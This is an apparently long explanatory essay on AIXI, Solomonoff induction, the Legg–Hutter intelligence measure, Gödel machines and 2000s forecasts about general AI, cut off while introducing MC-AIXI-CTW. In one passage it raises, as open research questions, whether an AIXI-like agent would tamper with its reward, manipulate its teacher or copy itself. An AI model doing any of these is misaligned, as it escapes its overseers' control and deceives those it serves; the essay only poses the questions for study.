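# How well theory-first expectations about general AI anticipated the deep learning era

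## What is a formal model of intelligence?

A formal model of intelligence is an ideal agent or predictor defined exactly enough that mathematicians can prove theorems about it. The best-known one is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a one-line rule for choosing actions that maximize average reward across every environment a computer program could simulate. No computer can run AIXI, but in the 2000s a small group of researchers took a theory-first approach to general AI. They held that work should start from a definition of this kind, and that practical systems would follow once somebody found versions that a computer can run.

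The systems that arrived after 2012 came mostly from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, rather than from this theory. But the theory survived. Hutter and his former student Shane Legg both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (2026) with Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* calls AIXI the best-understood limit of machine intelligence, and grants that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. What the theory was good for is therefore an open question, and answering it requires some knowledge of the mathematics.

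### The researchers and the field around them

This line of work begins with Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI began as a field. Solomonoff wanted machines to learn by weighing probabilities. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) writes that Marvin Minsky and others preferred logic and that their approach won, though he admits this account is a caricature. Solomonoff published a theory of prediction in 1964, and Hutter later extended it to agents that act.

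Much of the later work took place at IDSIA, a small AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland. Legg wrote a doctoral thesis there under Hutter, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008). Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on related but more computable ideas, was on the thesis committee. In the thesis, Legg thanks the Swiss National Science Foundation for backing research too speculative for many other funders. Two years later Legg co-founded DeepMind. The Singularity Institute, a US non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took an interest in the same mathematics because it was worried about superintelligent machines. It gave an award to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

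Mainstream AI in 2005 focused on narrow applications. The American newspaper article *Winning car needs no driver* (Boyd, 2005) described a race that October in which five driverless vehicles crossed 132 miles of desert road, along with programs that design jet engines. Hutter gives several reasons why most researchers avoided defining intelligence: the subject was old, difficult and politically charged; narrow applications did not need a definition; computer scientists cared mainly about algorithms; and many believed that no mathematical definition was possible. Hutter had a rival programme, but the psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar complaint from outside the field in 2009. In MIT News' *Rethinking artificial intelligence*, he regretted that since the 1980s researchers had cared more about getting software to market than about principles of intelligence.

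### Programs as hypotheses

The theory starts from the problem of induction, which is how to draw conclusions about the unseen from what one has seen. Legg's example is the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people expect 9 next, but the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) fits the four numbers equally well and gives 33. Some principle beyond fit to the data has to explain why 9 is the better guess.

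*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces the ideas behind an answer through the history of philosophy. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham preferring the simplest. Thomas Bayes gave a rule for revising one's confidence in each theory as evidence comes in, but the rule requires a list of theories and a degree of confidence in each before any evidence, known as the prior. Solomonoff proposed a list of every computer program. A program that prints a sequence is an exact hypothesis about that sequence, and its length is a natural measure of how simple the hypothesis is.

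This gauge has a name. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. In symbols:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length, and U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. A million ones in a row have low complexity, since a very short program prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is likely to be much shorter than a list of the results. Changing U, like changing the programming language, changes the complexity by at most a constant, because any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program.

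Solomonoff induction makes predictions using every program that fits the data, giving shorter programs more weight. A program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ, the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose someone has observed 010101 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that only three programs fit.

| Length of program | Weight | Share of the total | Next bit |
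|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 2⁻⁵ = 32/1024 | 32/37 | 0 |
| 8 bits | 2⁻⁸ = 4/1024 | 4/37 | 0 |
| 10 bits | 2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1024 | 1/37 | 1 |

The probability that the next bit is 0 is then (32 + 4)/37 = 36/37, or about 97%. If a 0 arrives, the 10-bit program drops out and the 5-bit program holds 32/36 of the remaining weight. If a 1 arrives, the other two programs drop out and the 10-bit program holds all of the weight. Learning is only this elimination of programs. In the full theory, infinitely many programs survive at every step, and the hypotheses also include random processes.

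In 1978 Solomonoff proved a limit on this predictor's total error when the data come from a process μ, which may be random as long as a program can compute its probabilities. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true one. Over an infinite sequence, the expected sum of these errors is at most (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ), or roughly 0.35 times the complexity of μ. For a process that takes 100 bits to describe, the expected total error is below 35. The proof uses the fact that μ is itself one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with a weight of 2^−K(μ), so the mixture always gives the data at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives them. This would be impossible if the predictor's expected errors kept adding up without limit.

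### From prediction to action

Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, which only receives observations, an agent also takes actions that change what it observes next. The usual framework for this is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time.

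*Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Legg and Hutter set out their definition of intelligence, illustrates the framework with a game. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time, while guessing zero or two wins only a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Chess fits the same framework, with a reward for a winning move and zero for every other move.

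If the agent knew the true environment, the best action would be a matter of calculation. Hutter's step was to replace the unknown environment with Solomonoff's mixture of all programs. In cycle k of a lifetime of m cycles, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^−ℓ(q)

where a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and the braces show what each maximum or sum runs over. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

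- The last sum runs over environment programs q. A program counts only if, when fed the agent's actions, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question. Since the past ones are already fixed, every program that contradicts the agent's history drops out. Each survivor adds 2^−ℓ(q), as in Solomonoff induction.
- The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
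- Each Σ over an observation and reward averages over what the environment might return at that step.
- Each max picks the best action at that step, given everything the agent would have seen by then.
- The arg max at the front returns the action that starts the best plan.

The alternation of max and Σ resembles a chess program's search, except that it averages over possible replies, while the chess program assumes the worst one. Suppose that one cycle remains and two programs still fit the history. In the 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. In the 12-bit program, the rewards are swapped. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI presses left, for an expected reward of 0.8. If more cycles remained, an action that reveals which program is true could be worth a lower reward now, because the information raises later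 rewards in the same sum. The formula therefore accounts for the value of exploration without a separate term for it.

### What AIXI provably does, and why no computer can run it

Genewein and colleagues state that no agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments weighted by Solomonoff's prior. AIXI may still do badly in any particular environment. Legg gives the example of two unmarked doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to none, with no way back. Without advance information, AIXI and any other agent can only guess. Learning can also be slow. Specifying one button among a million takes about 20 bits, but an agent without hints must press half a million buttons on average before it finds the one that gives a reward. Solomonoff's predictor makes errors in proportion to K(μ), whereas the number of errors an acting agent makes can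 grow as 2^K(μ).

Hutter also proved that AIXI is optimal in other senses. The simplest is Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Another applies to classes of environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes. If some agent can eventually match the best possible performance in every environment in such a class, a version of AIXI restricted to that class will too. AIXI is also guaranteed to learn to predict correctly the consequences of the actions it actually takes.

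*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) undermined much of the case for AIXI's optimality. When the class contains all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even doing nothing, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it for ever and punishes any deviation. The result on forgiving environments does not extend to the full class, since no agent can meet its condition there. The average over environments is also less objective than it looks, because it depends on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine adds only a constant number of errors for Solomonoff's predictor, but it can make AIXI perform very badly. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives high weight to an environment in which any departure from some fixed policy leads to zero reward for ever. AIXI then follows that policy for as long as it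 expects a modest reward from it, so it never finds out that departing would have been safe. In a prediction task, it could settle for getting one bit in three right, which is worse than chance.

How much this matters depends on whether some machines are more natural than others. Leike and Hutter regard their own examples as unnatural, but nobody has found a criterion that excludes them. In 2012 Hutter had called AIXI "essentially uniquely defined" given any "reasonable" universal machine, but the 2015 results show that this claim depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". One fix, noted in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), is to make the agent explore more, but this departs from the original formula. Objective guarantees are difficult to prove, according to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), because an agent meant for every environment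 cannot rely on the usual simplifying assumptions, such as that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past.

AIXI cannot be computed exactly because its formula sums over all programs that reproduce the agent's history, and some programs run forever without producing the next output. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which ones will. At best, an algorithm could keep improving its answer and eventually get it right, without any way to tell when it has done so. Computer scientists call such a problem limit-computable. Hutter described AIXI in these terms for a fixed, finite lifetime. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the standard version, with an unlimited future, is not even limit-computable, partly because no such algorithm can settle whether two actions are exactly tied. An agent that accepts a tiny shortfall from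 the optimum is limit-computable, provided that future value is also defined slightly differently.

Even with a perfect predictor, planning would be infeasible. With four possible actions and ten possible responses per step, looking 20 steps ahead by brute force means examining 40²⁰ futures, about 10³². AIXI also cannot represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable.

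### The Legg–Hutter measure

If AIXI is the best agent by some standard, one can turn the standard into a scale and place other agents on it. Legg and Hutter began by collecting definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure puts this into symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ{μ} 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

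π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over all computable environments, and the factor 2^−K(μ) gives simple ones more weight. An agent that earned the full reward in one environment with a complexity K(μ) of 10 bits and nothing in any other would score 2^−10, or 1/1024. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low, because it would have failed if the rules had changed even slightly. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, as long as the same universal machine defines both AIXI and the measure.

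Such a scale had practical as well as philosophical appeal. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, argued that without a precise definition the search for general AI would have no reliable way to measure its progress. But the score can only be approximated, since K is not computable, and the weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Ockham's razor as a ground for the weighting. The objection has some force, because even if simple hypotheses make good first guesses when learning, it does not follow that success in simple environments should count for more in a definition of intelligence. The score also depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy,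 including doing nothing, some choice of machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

### Neural networks, gradient descent and alignment

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is made up of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple curve or threshold to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The network's input might be the pixels of a picture or the words of a text, and its output a label or a guess at the next word. A network with many layers is called deep. Designers choose how the units are arranged, and training sets the weights.

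Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. It measures the network's error on some examples, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w, where w = 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so w should go up. Increasing w by a tenth of the slope's size moves it to 2.6, which brings the output to 5.2 and the squared error down to 0.64. Large networks repeat this with billions of weights. Unlike Solomonoff induction, which averages over every hypothesis that fits the data, gradient descent keeps one setting of the weights and improves it gradually, with no general guarantee of finding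 the best.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Nothing in the AIXI equation corresponds to this. AIXI maximises a reward signal, and the equation reflects the wishes of whoever set up that signal only through the reward values. Trained networks raise the problem in another form, because developers choose the error to reduce and the training examples but do not write the resulting behaviour.

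### Three uses of a formal model

A formal model of intelligence can serve as a definition, a blueprint or a basis for forecasts, and success in one role implies little about success in the others.

As a definition, the model specifies the best possible behaviour given unlimited computation. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) treats AIXI this way and compares it to the minimax principle in decision theory, which picks out the choice with the least bad worst case but gives no method for finding it. A definition can be useful even if nobody builds what it defines. It fails if it misses what people mean by intelligence or if it depends on an arbitrary choice, which is why the results on universal machines are a problem for AIXI.

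Using a formal model as a blueprint is more demanding, because the test is whether deriving systems from the equation produces better ones than other approaches do. Hutter described a top-down programme that starts from the general principle and derives workable approximations. Veness and colleagues built an agent that replaced both the planning and the learning in AIXI with algorithms that an ordinary computer can run. Legg wrote in 2008 that the practical methods so far were "a mere shadow" of the theory behind them. Eighteen years later, Genewein and colleagues still describe practical algorithms that scale as elusive. They suggest comparing the theory with thermodynamics, which does not directly tell an engineer how to build a modern engine.

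Formal models of intelligence can support two kinds of forecast, bounds on what any agent could do and predictions of how agents would behave. Genewein and colleagues propose to reason about superintelligence through bounds, by asking what even an ideal agent could not do, such as learn from less data than the theory allows. Hutter lists questions about the behaviour of an AIXI-like robot in society, including whether it would tamper with its own reward, manipulate its teacher or make copies of itself, and hopes that mathematics will one day give "definite answers". A bound applies to neural networks as much as to anything else that computes, though it may be too far above what real systems can do to be informative about them. A forecast of behaviour applies to real machines only if they resemble the ideal agent in the relevant respect, and no theorem about AIXI can establish that.

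## What did theory-first researchers expect in the 2000s?

The theory-first researchers of the 2000s shared much of their mathematics but expected different things from it. Hutter thought AIXI had settled the conceptual problems of AI and left only computational ones. Schmidhuber expected the next upheaval in computing to come from provably optimal search through programs. Legg was more cautious, and listed scaled-down versions of AIXI as one of several routes to intelligent machines. The Singularity Institute agreed that theory should come first, but the theory it had in mind described the parts of a mind and how they fit together, and owed little to AIXI.

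### Hutter's top-down programme

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argued that AI would be hard even with unlimited computing power. Perfect chess would become trivial, since a program could search every line of play, but driving a car or surviving in the wild would remain hard because nobody had stated exactly what problem a driver or an animal has to solve. He offered AIXI as an exact statement of that problem. The remaining task was to reduce the computation it required.

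Hutter's first attempt was AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Before acting, it searches for proofs that particular programs never overestimate their own future reward. In each cycle, it runs every program for which it found a proof and follows the one with the highest estimate. AIXItl ranks above every other agent within the same limits by his ordering of agents, but it needs on the order of t × 2^l steps per cycle. If l is 100, about the length of a 12-letter word in a text file, there are up to 2^100 programs, or about 10^30. A computer that ran a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years for each action.

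Hutter did not think AIXI's computational problems counted against the theory. He wrote in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that the theory solves all the conceptual problems and that "only" computational problems remain (the quotation marks are his). He compared AIXI to quantum electrodynamics, which in principle covers all of chemistry. The comparison is apt, but it also limits his claim, because chemists cannot solve the equations of quantum electrodynamics exactly for most molecules and rely on approximation and experiment.

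Like AIXI, Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, but it had started a whole field of computable approximations with many applications. Hutter expected a similar burst of work on computable versions of AIXI if it turned out to have equally strong properties. He admitted that this condition did not yet hold and that "victory cannot be claimed yet", because a convincing sense in which AIXI is optimal was still missing.

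Three years later Hutter sounded more confident. MC-AIXI-CTW, the runnable approximation by Veness and colleagues, had learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman without knowing the rules, and Hutter wrote that this finally quieted the complaint that his work was only a theory. He thought a variant might learn hundreds of other arcade games. He compared his theory to string theory in physics, describing each as the most promising candidate for unifying its field. Researchers could then regard their existing methods as approximations of a single ideal, much as physicists relate limited models to a deeper one. The comparison was awkward because no experiment had confirmed string theory.

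In the same article, Hutter called AIXI a "gold standard" that practical general-purpose programs should aim for, but he gave no date for this. He observed that most AI research works bottom-up, from particular algorithms to a wider range of uses, and suggested that "maybe" truly intelligent machines would arrive when this approach and his own meet in the middle. He thought the future rate of progress was "virtually impossible to predict", but he was confident that his own theory would keep advancing and would speed up the rest of the field.

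A program that compresses text well has to find regularities in it, and the same regularities help to predict what comes next. In 2006 Hutter therefore launched a cash-prize contest for compressing text from Wikipedia. He argued that the ultimate compressor of the encyclopedia would have to "understand" all human knowledge, and he called compression a promising and measurable path to general AI.

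### Schmidhuber and the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003) went further in *The New AI*, announcing a new kind of AI that would replace heuristics, or rules of thumb without guarantees, with general methods that are provably optimal. Schmidhuber (2007) gave his reasons in *2006*, an outlook on the following 25 years. He wrote that a researcher can make a mark either by building something that solves an unsolved problem, such as beating the best human Go player, or by proving that an algorithm is optimal for an important class of problems. He granted that practical success would outweigh any lack of theory, but added that, unlike a theorem, which is permanent, such a system may be replaced by a better heuristic within a year.

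The most ambitious design in this programme was a computer that uses proofs to improve itself. Schmidhuber described it in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be a poor one, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it.
2. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code and anything known about the environment. They also define a utility function, which states what counts as success.
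3. The searcher generates pairs, each made up of a candidate program and an attempted proof. The proof has to establish that switching to the candidate now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
4. When it finds a valid proof, the machine runs the candidate, which may rewrite any part of the code, including the searcher.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching for a better rewrite. A valid proof therefore shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for any later one, and Schmidhuber concluded that the machine cannot get stuck with a change that blocks a better one. In his example, a robot has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying at home, so it changes that part of its plan and leaves the details for later.

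Schmidhuber saw the Gödel machine as an advance on AIXItl. Hutter's algorithm can never change its own method of searching for proofs, so its overhead is always the same, which Schmidhuber put at a factor of far more than 10^1000 in typical cases. A Gödel machine could in principle prove that a faster searcher would be better and then switch to it. But that first proof is difficult to find, and the machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful with the time and memory it has, however large the benefit.

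People objected at the time that computers could not prove non-trivial theorems without human help. Schmidhuber replied in a list of frequently asked questions that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, already depended heavily on automated search, and that humans face the same fundamental limits. This is a good argument that such machines are possible, but it barely addresses the concern that they would be too slow. The paper itself leaves open which theorems a designer should supply as axioms so that the machine does not have to prove everything from scratch.

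Some of Schmidhuber's optimism came from a smaller program that did run, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver. It searches through programs and limits each one's running time according to its prior probability, so a program with a probability of 1% gets at most 1% of the search time. It also stores its solutions for later tasks. Schmidhuber first trained it to write any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which took about a third of a day on a personal computer. Within a few more days, it reused part of that solution to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between pegs, for any number of disks. The shortest solution for 30 disks has 2^30 − 1 moves, more than a billion.

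Other learning programs of the time tended to fail on much smaller stacks. But the puzzle suits this kind of search unusually well, because a very short program that calls itself can solve it at any size. Schmidhuber had also given the system instructions for writing such programs, some moves specific to the task, and a helpful problem to practise on first. So the experiment was weak evidence about problems with no short solution, such as recognising a face.

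*The New AI* ends by forecasting that the next radical change in computing would come around 2015. Schmidhuber based the date on what he considered the great moments in computing, each separated by about half the previous gap: the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Babbage's programmable computer about two centuries later, the work of Gödel, Turing and the engineer Konrad Zuse about a century after that, and the World Wide Web in 1990. He called this a naive guess "driven by wishful thinking", but he was "confident" that the upheaval, "if any", would involve universal learning algorithms and Gödel machine-style search. He contrasted these with feedforward neural networks, which produce outputs without any memory of earlier inputs and which he thought too limited.

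By 2006 Schmidhuber had become more guarded. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he conceded that nobody had built a practical Gödel machine and that universal methods were not yet feasible. Much of the paper is about recurrent neural networks, whose feedback connections let them retain information about earlier inputs. A large enough recurrent network can in principle compute anything an ordinary computer can. Adjusting its weights by gradient descent is therefore a way of searching through programs, which is how he connected these networks to the theory.

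The networks also worked, at least on small problems. Schmidhuber and his colleagues favoured a design called Long Short-Term Memory, or LSTM. In one experiment Schmidhuber described, researchers trained an LSTM network on strings of a's followed by equally many b's and then equally many c's, with at most ten of each letter. The network could then handle strings with a thousand of each. On a database of spoken digits, LSTM networks did about as well as the standard speech recognition method.

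In the outlook to 2031, Schmidhuber predicted that the theoretical and practical strands would converge and, with faster hardware, produce "rather general" problem solvers that surpass most or all humans in many commercially important domains. He called this prediction trivial because so many experts would agree with it. He mentioned practical Gödel machines for about 2031 only when asking whether they would start a runaway process of self-improvement.

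The same outlook also gives hardware a large role, which is a rather different account of progress from the one about theorems. Computers had been getting about a thousand times faster per euro every decade, and Schmidhuber wrote that much of the practical progress since 1990 came from this, with data from the web as another source. He saw few fundamental breakthroughs in algorithms over the period, and he expected many hard tasks to become easy on faster machines without fundamentally new algorithms.

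### Legg's three routes

Legg made a more modest case in the last chapter of his thesis. He argued that nobody could rule out superintelligent machines in the foreseeable future, so people should start thinking about the consequences. He described three ways such machines might come about but gave no probabilities for them in the thesis, though he published a dated forecast elsewhere.

One was to scale AIXI down. Legg listed several attempts, including AIXItl and a learning rule he had developed with Hutter, along with related work such as the Gödel machine. He judged that none of them came close to the power of the original. His own theorems ruled out a simple algorithm that predicts every sequence up to a moderate complexity, so he suggested trying to predict only the sequences that a computer can generate with limited time and memory. How best to characterise these sequences was an open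 problem.

Legg then suggested that a breakthrough was perhaps more likely to come "from the opposite direction" to Hutter's programme, in which the definition comes first and the algorithm follows from it. In this scenario, somebody would discover an elegant and powerful algorithm that efficiently predicts many kinds of sequence, and its structure would then define a natural measure of complexity for machines with limited resources. Legg did not say what the algorithm would look like. He named neural networks as one technique that might suddenly advance, along with Bayesian networks, reasoning engines and "a dozen other techniques", and he considered true breakthroughs highly unpredictable.

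Another possible route to general AI was to simulate the brain. Legg noted that the neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for language, planning and perception, has much the same layered structure throughout. When experimenters rewired newborn ferrets to swap the inputs to the visual and auditory regions, each region learned to process its new input. This suggested a single learning mechanism that researchers might copy without first understanding everything the brain does with it.

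Legg also estimated the computing power this would take. A human cortex has about 10^14 connections between neurons, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second, which gives 10^16 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 could perform about 10^15. Legg called his estimate crude and added that if it were a hundred times too low, a powerful enough machine would take another ten years to arrive.

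The remaining route was artificial evolution. Natural evolution selects for spreading genes, and intelligence helps with that only in some circumstances. A programmer could select for intelligence directly, given a way to score it, and Legg proposed basing the score on the measure he had devised with Hutter. Agents would start with very simple problems and move on to harder ones, while the programmer kept checking that they could still solve the simple ones. The theory would define the goal of the search and leave the design of the agents to evolution. Legg did not know how well the measure would guide evolution or what form the agents should take, and he thought that even decades of hardware progress might not be enough.

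### The Singularity Institute's theory of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's main researcher, wanted to build a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve its own code. Legg reports that the institute listed a paper on AIXI among its core readings, and that Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, was examining whether the theory could help in studying the safety of intelligent machines. The institute did not base its plans for building such a machine on AIXI.

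Yudkowsky's main design paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, divides a mind into five layers: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The paper draws on cognitive science and evolutionary psychology, and it has no counterpart to the AIXI equation. In *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*, a recruitment text from about 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that he was using a considerably deeper successor to this theory. He argued that a deeper theory would save time and might let the project succeed with fewer people, though they would have to be brilliant.

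*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical essay on his record as a forecaster, collects these passages along with earlier ones. In 2001 the institute was promoting Flare, a new programming language for the project, promising that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. That year Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The essay deliberately selects unfavourable examples, and Yudkowsky later disowned everything he had written before 2003, so the date is poor evidence of what he thought by the end of the decade. But in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he still defended the idea that a small team with deep insights could build such an AI.

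Before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg disagreed with the institute about strategy. He had the impression that it considered general AI too dangerous to pursue except through one centrally coordinated effort to design a provably correct system. He thought betting on one such heavily constrained design was almost certain to fail. He thought the institute should instead back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and concentrate on safety once one of them got close to general AI.

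People still disagree about what Yudkowsky meant in his 2008 posts criticizing neural networks. Some readers take them to mean that networks would never achieve much. His defenders answer that he never denied that networks can work, and that he gave examples of working ones. They say his main objection was that a trained network is a black box, which nobody could make safe enough to trust with great power, whereas a system designed from the start for mathematical analysis might be safe enough. They concede that he was wrong about the timing, but add that nearly everyone was. In 2008, results from a contest on recognizing handwritten digits were among the best that networks had achieved.

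The working examples rule out the crudest version of the charge, but they do not make the forecast correct. Someone who thinks that networks will work eventually, but plans for a few programmers with a deep theory to succeed first, has still predicted which approach is faster. Better performance from networks does not refute the separate claim about safety.

### Sceptics of the time

Most AI researchers in 2008 doubted they would live to see a truly intelligent machine. The topic was almost taboo, Legg wrote, and researchers assured the public that the most intelligent computer was perhaps as smart as an ant. They had reason to be careful, because the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and the failures that followed cost the field much of its funding. They had this doubt about any project for general AI. Few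 academics knew about AIXI, and those who did objected mainly that nobody could compute it.

The computer scientist Pei Wang had a more basic disagreement, about what intelligence is. Since the 1990s he had defined it as a system's ability to adapt when it has too little knowledge and too few resources for the tasks it faces. As *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains, this means the system has limited memory and time, works in real time, and faces tasks its designers did not specify in advance. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment, but it has unlimited resources, so by Wang's definition it is not intelligent.

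A chess player with unlimited time can examine every line of play and needs no judgement. With three minutes left, the player has to choose which few moves to consider, and on Wang's view intelligence lies in that choice. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that intelligence in this sense does not guarantee success. It means making the fullest use of whatever knowledge and resources a system has. An agent with a tiny memory could then be more intelligent than one that beats it by brute force. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, depends only on the rewards.

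Hutter had in effect argued the opposite through his choice of examples in 2003, which suggested that stating the problem is harder than solving it with limited computing power. Unlimited computing power would solve chess, but someone would still have to specify what a driver or an animal is trying to do. If Wang was right, the ideal agent is a poor blueprint, because it has unlimited computing power and so offers little guidance on how to manage with less. Schmidhuber's position was somewhere in between, since the utility function of a Gödel machine can take computing time into account, including time spent searching for proofs.

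### The claims side by side

The table groups the main claims into those about mechanism (the method that would lead to general AI), milestones (what machines would achieve and when), and resources (the computing power or people required). In 2003 Schmidhuber was much surer of the method than of the date. The Singularity Institute had been confident about both in 2001.

| Source | Claim | Type | Confidence expressed |
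|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter, 2009 | AIXI solves the conceptual problems of AI, and computational ones remain | Mechanism | High |
| Hutter, 2012 | Top-down and bottom-up research may meet and produce truly intelligent machines | Mechanism | Low: "maybe" |
| Schmidhuber, 2003 | Any upheaval around 2015 will involve universal learners and search like a Gödel machine's | Mechanism | High: "confident" |
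| Legg, 2008 | Scaled-down AIXI, brain simulation or evolution might each work | Mechanism | Low: he could not rule them out |
| Schmidhuber, 2003 | The next radical change in computing comes by 2015 | Milestone | Low: "wishful thinking" |
| Schmidhuber, 2007 | By 2031, general problem solvers outdo most people in many commercial domains | Milestone | High: a "trivial" prediction |
| Schmidhuber, 2007 | Practical Gödel machines begin runaway self-improvement around 2031 | Milestone | None: he only asked the question |
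| Yudkowsky, 2001, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* | His team's AI surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020 | Milestone | High: he named 2008 or 2010 as probable |
| Schmidhuber, 2006 | Some computers match the brain's raw computing power by 2015 | Resources | Fairly high: he cited frequent estimates |
| Legg, 2008 | About 10^16 operations per second match a human cortex | Resources | Low: a "crude estimate" |
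| Yudkowsky, about 2005, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* | A deep enough theory lets a few brilliant people build general AI | Resources | Moderate: the project "may" need fewer people |

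## How far did working approximations of AIXI get?

Hutter's claim for his top-down programme was the easiest of these to test, because researchers could build scaled-down versions of AIXI and see what those versions learned. By 2010, one version could play a simplified Pacman. Three years later, a neural network designed without reference to AIXI learned to play arcade games from screen pixels, which was close to what Hutter had hoped for from his own approach.

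### Searching through every program

AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, is impractical because it has to consider too many programs, about 10^30 for a limit of 100 bits. Faster hardware barely helps, because every extra bit doubles the number of programs. A computer a thousand times faster could raise the limit by only ten bits, little more than one typed character, while a program that spells out the rules of chess takes thousands of bits in any ordinary programming language. Hutter conceded in 2012 that AIXItl was still "computationally intractable".

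AIXItl builds on a search method that the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin search works on problems where a computer can check a proposed solution. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^−ℓ of the total time, so it is practical only when a very short program can solve the problem. If a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, the search takes about 2^20 × 1,000 steps, or roughly a billion, which a modern computer can do in seconds. If the shortest program that solves it in 1,000 steps has 100 bits, the search takes about 10^33 steps, or 40 quadrillion years at a billion steps per second.

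Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which solved the Towers of Hanoi, extended this limit because it can find a long program quickly if most of that program is already stored from earlier solutions. Hutter called it the first practical implementation of universal search. Other attempts stayed closer to AIXI but did not get far. Hutter and Jan Poland ran a brute-force version on repeated games with two players and two moves each, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Sergey Pankov proposed randomly sampling programs, favoring shorter ones, instead of running them all.

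### Planning by random sampling

Veness and colleagues stopped searching through general programs. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps the outline of the AIXI equation but replaces its two computationally demanding parts, planning and learning, with fast algorithms from other fields. "MC" stands for Monte Carlo, meaning random sampling, and "CTW" for context tree weighting, a method from data compression.

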